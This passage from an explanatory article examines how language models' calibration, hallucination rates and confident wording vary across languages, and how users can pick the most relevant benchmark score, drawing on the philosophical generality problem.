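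The gap also appeared when Llama 3 wrote its own answers and rated its confidence from 1 to 9, which is closer to what a chatbot user might ask for. On factual questions, the calibration error was 26.9 points in English and 41.1 in other languages. Zhou and colleagues reduced the error by taking confidence from layers shortly before the last one. When they chose the layers separately for each language, Llama 3's average error on the exam fell from 22.4 points to 6.0. This method requires access to the model's internals and some questions with known answers in each language.

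### Passing on a question or declining to answer

A model's confidence can affect users even if they never see it. Some systems have a small, cheap model answer first and send the question to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is low. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), which examines such systems, cites earlier evidence that calibration is worse in low-resource languages and in languages unlike English. If the small model is overconfident in Swahili, the system will keep wrong answers to questions that it would have sent to the larger model in English.

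A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low has the same problem. Suppose the invented model above answers only when its confidence is at least 80%. It then declines half the questions in each language, but 10% of its English answers and 35% of its Thai answers are wrong. A user who assumed that its answers were reliable because it declines some questions would trust the Thai answers too much.

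A model may decline more often in one language for reasons unrelated to whether it would answer correctly. For example, the voting audit that Gardner reported found a higher rate of unanswered questions in Spanish, but that count included technical errors. A test of declining therefore has to record how many of the declined questions the model would have got wrong.

### False details in 30 languages

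Researchers call fluent but false text from a model a hallucination. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimates how much of a model's text is false in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles in those languages, and 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered them. A detector compared each answer with the article and marked the tokens it classified as false.

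The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected its count:

estimated rate = (precision × marked tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of marked tokens that are false, and recall is the share of false tokens that the detector marks. If the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, then 600 of the marked tokens are false. Those 600 are 75% of all the false tokens, so the estimated total is 800, or 8% of the 10,000 tokens.

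On average, between 7% and 12% of the words in the answers were false, depending on the model. The rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.8%), whose Wikipedia has only 18,000 articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.8%). Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more false words in total but not a larger share of them.

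This result doesn't fit a simple decline from high-resource to low-resource languages, but it is weak evidence that the models are as reliable in Sindhi as in German. The questions came from each language's own Wikipedia, so they differed in subject and perhaps in difficulty. The rate also doesn't count what an answer leaves out, and a short, vague answer contains little that could be false.

The detector may be less accurate in some languages than the correction assumes. The researchers tested it on errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. People marked those errors in only five languages, all high-resource, and for the other 25 the researchers relied on GPT-4's labels. In the five languages, the two kinds of label led to similar estimates (a correlation of 0.83), but that doesn't show how well the detector works in the others, such as Sindhi.

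An earlier study, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), did find a difference between high-resource and low-resource languages. It had Llama, Qwen and Aya models write biographies in 19 languages and compared the biographies with Wikipedia. The task may explain the different result, since a biography requires many specific facts. Better hallucination detectors could help settle the question, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) provides artificial examples in 215 languages for training them.

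Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that smaller models hallucinated more, as did models that officially support more languages. The second finding comes from only a few model families. Even so, a long list of supported languages does not guarantee accurate answers in them.

### How people respond to confident wording

Few users ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, but many notice whether an answer begins "I think" or "It's definitely". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how well such wording matches accuracy and how people respond to it.

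In one study, GPT-4o and two Llama models answered 7,494 exam questions in five languages, with examples in the prompt that led them to express certainty or doubt. People rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the Llama models' expressions. GPT-4o's wording roughly matched how speakers of each language usually express certainty. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were hesitant. In Mandarin, 80% expressed strong certainty, compared with 42% in English.

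In the second part, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", along with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. The table combines the two parts (all figures in %):

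| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers that were wrong | 19.0 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Its strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 11.7 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. The risk is more than 50% higher in Japanese than in English, both because more of the strongly worded answers were wrong and because people relied on strong wording more often.

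Strong wording was somewhat useful for judging whether GPT-4o's answers were correct. In English, its error rate was about 40% lower for strongly worded answers than for all its answers, and in the other three languages it was 30 to 35% lower. Strong wording was almost no help in judging the smallest Llama model's answers. In Japanese, 70% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 69% of all its answers.

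The risk figures apply only to strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese. But people relied on answers that expressed doubt more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra expressions of doubt protected them less. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers discount such expressions because they are common in the language.

The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, and it combines errors on exam questions with behaviour on geography questions. The models also date from 2024. Models rarely generate expressions of doubt unless prompted to, so the lack of a warning is not evidence of high confidence. Yet people relied on plain answers, with no sign of confidence or doubt, even more than on strongly worded ones. This probably matters more in everyday use than the exact percentages.

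### Asking again in another language

A person who speaks two languages can ask a model the same question in both and trust the answer if it stays the same. How much this helps depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes in both. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each language. In the first column below, its errors in the two languages are independent, and when both answers are wrong, they match a fifth of the time. In the second, it tends to fail on the same questions in both languages, and when both answers are wrong, they match three quarters of the time.

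| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 64% | 76% |
| Only one right | 32% | 8% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3.2% | 4% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.8% | 12% |
| If the answers agree, chance that they are right | 64 / 64.8 = 99% | 76 / 88 = 86% |
| If they differ, chance that the first is right | 16 / 35.2 = 45% | 4 / 12 = 33% |

If errors are independent, agreement means the answer is almost certainly right, but if errors are shared, agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 80% to 86%. Disagreement is a useful warning in both cases, because the first answer is then more likely to be wrong than right.

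It is more realistic to assume that the two answers share errors, because both come from the same parameters, trained on the same text. If that text repeats a false claim, the model may learn it once and express it in every language. Studies of model internals also support this assumption. An error in the middle layers, whose representations several languages share, can affect all of those languages, while an error at the last step is more likely to affect only one.

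Han and colleagues accordingly treat similar answers in different languages, even wrong ones, as a sign of shared internal representations. But it is hard to measure how often wrong answers coincide. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, counts only agreement on right answers, because it was not feasible, with the data available, to judge whether two wrong answers in different languages meant the same thing. The 86% is therefore an illustration, and the real figure will vary with the model, the languages and the question. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always coincide, so matching answers would be right only 94% of the time (64 / 68) even if errors were independent.

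As developers train models to answer consistently across languages, agreement may become a weaker sign that an answer is correct. Unless this training also removes errors, it makes the model repeat the same wrong answer in more languages.

The choice of the second language matters too, and English isn't always best. Diskind and colleagues had models work on a question in one language before answering in the user's. For facts with a Wikipedia article in only one language, accuracy rose by 6 points over a direct answer when the model worked in the language of the question, by 9 when it worked in English, and by 15 when it first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language. So someone asking in French about a small Japanese company should do better trying Japanese next. Xue and colleagues also found that accuracy and confidence estimates were best when a question about a country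 was in that country's language.

Two different answers can also both be right. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* points out that some medical tests treat Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language, although the test makers did not consult doctors in other countries. Asking another company's model is a more independent check, but not a fully independent one, since models from five companies gave the same outdated deadline for Arizona voters. An official page that states the deadline is better evidence than any number of matching answers.

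### Which test score applies to a question

Test scores don't depend on how confident a model sounds, but several scores can apply to the same answer. A user who asks about Nigerian land law in Hausa could look at the model's accuracy overall, in Hausa, or in Hausa on local law.

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, which explains justification or knowledge partly by the reliability of the process behind a belief (*Reliabilist Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The main example in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) is Smith, who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The particular events that led to her belief happened only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and her process belongs to many types. These include forming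 a belief by sight, recognising a tree from the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). The types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilists can't determine whether her belief is justified until they specify which type counts.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of choosing a type to suit each case, it must give sensible verdicts, and it must rest on reliability without bringing in another standard such as good evidence. They argue that common sense, science and context all fail to supply such a principle, and conclude that reliabilism looks hopeless.

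Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, replies that every plausible theory of justification faces the same difficulty, since people often trust a belief because the method behind it has a good record. In one of his examples, a doctor judges a heart patient to be at low risk using a short set of questions that she knows is more reliable than doctors' own judgement. Her belief is justified, but any theory has to explain why the record of those questions is the relevant one.

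Bishop contrasts her with Paula, who does thousands of correct sums from noon to 4:55 and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. Paula's beliefs formed between noon and five have an excellent record, but that record doesn't support her optimism. Conee (2013) disputes Bishop's argument in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Whoever is right about justification, a Hausa speaker who trusts a chatbot because of its average over 42 languages makes a mistake like Paula's, because almost all of that average comes from other languages.

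The philosopher James Beebe proposed narrowing the type for as long as this changes the success rate. A description of recognising trees should therefore include good light, which affects success, but not the day of the week, which doesn't. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that this rule fails if taken literally. Any type with a mixed record can be divided into the cases that turned out right and those that turned out wrong, which changes the success rate. The narrowing therefore can't stop until the type is always right or always wrong, and "reliable" then means only "true".

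Excluding divisions that refer to the outcome doesn't fully fix the rule. Someone who calls every large-leaved tree a maple will usually be right near maple trees, but only by luck. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B scored well on true Korean sentences because it labelled almost every sentence true.

Users can still borrow Beebe's idea, because they need a useful estimate and not a theory of justification. They can narrow the type by features they know before they see the answer, and stop when the test becomes too small to tell them anything. With invented figures:

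| Test | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| This model, all languages | 10,000 | 92% |
| This model in Hausa | 1,000 | 85% |
| This model in Hausa on local law | 20 | 60% |

The 60% score on local law is imprecise, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. But a model that was really 85% accurate on local law would score this low less than one time in a hundred, so a user with a question about local law should go by the 60%. If the test had only five questions and the model got three right, a model with 85% accuracy would do that badly about one time in six. The Hausa score would then be the better starting point, though perhaps too optimistic.

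The most important features to match between a published test and the user's own use are the exact model, the language, whether the subject is local, whether the model writes its answer or picks an option, and whether it can search the web. Each of these changed accuracy by more than ten points in at least one of the tests described earlier. If no published test is similar enough, users can ask the model questions they already know the answers to. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that even a few questions help when they tested models on ten mathematics templates in a new language.
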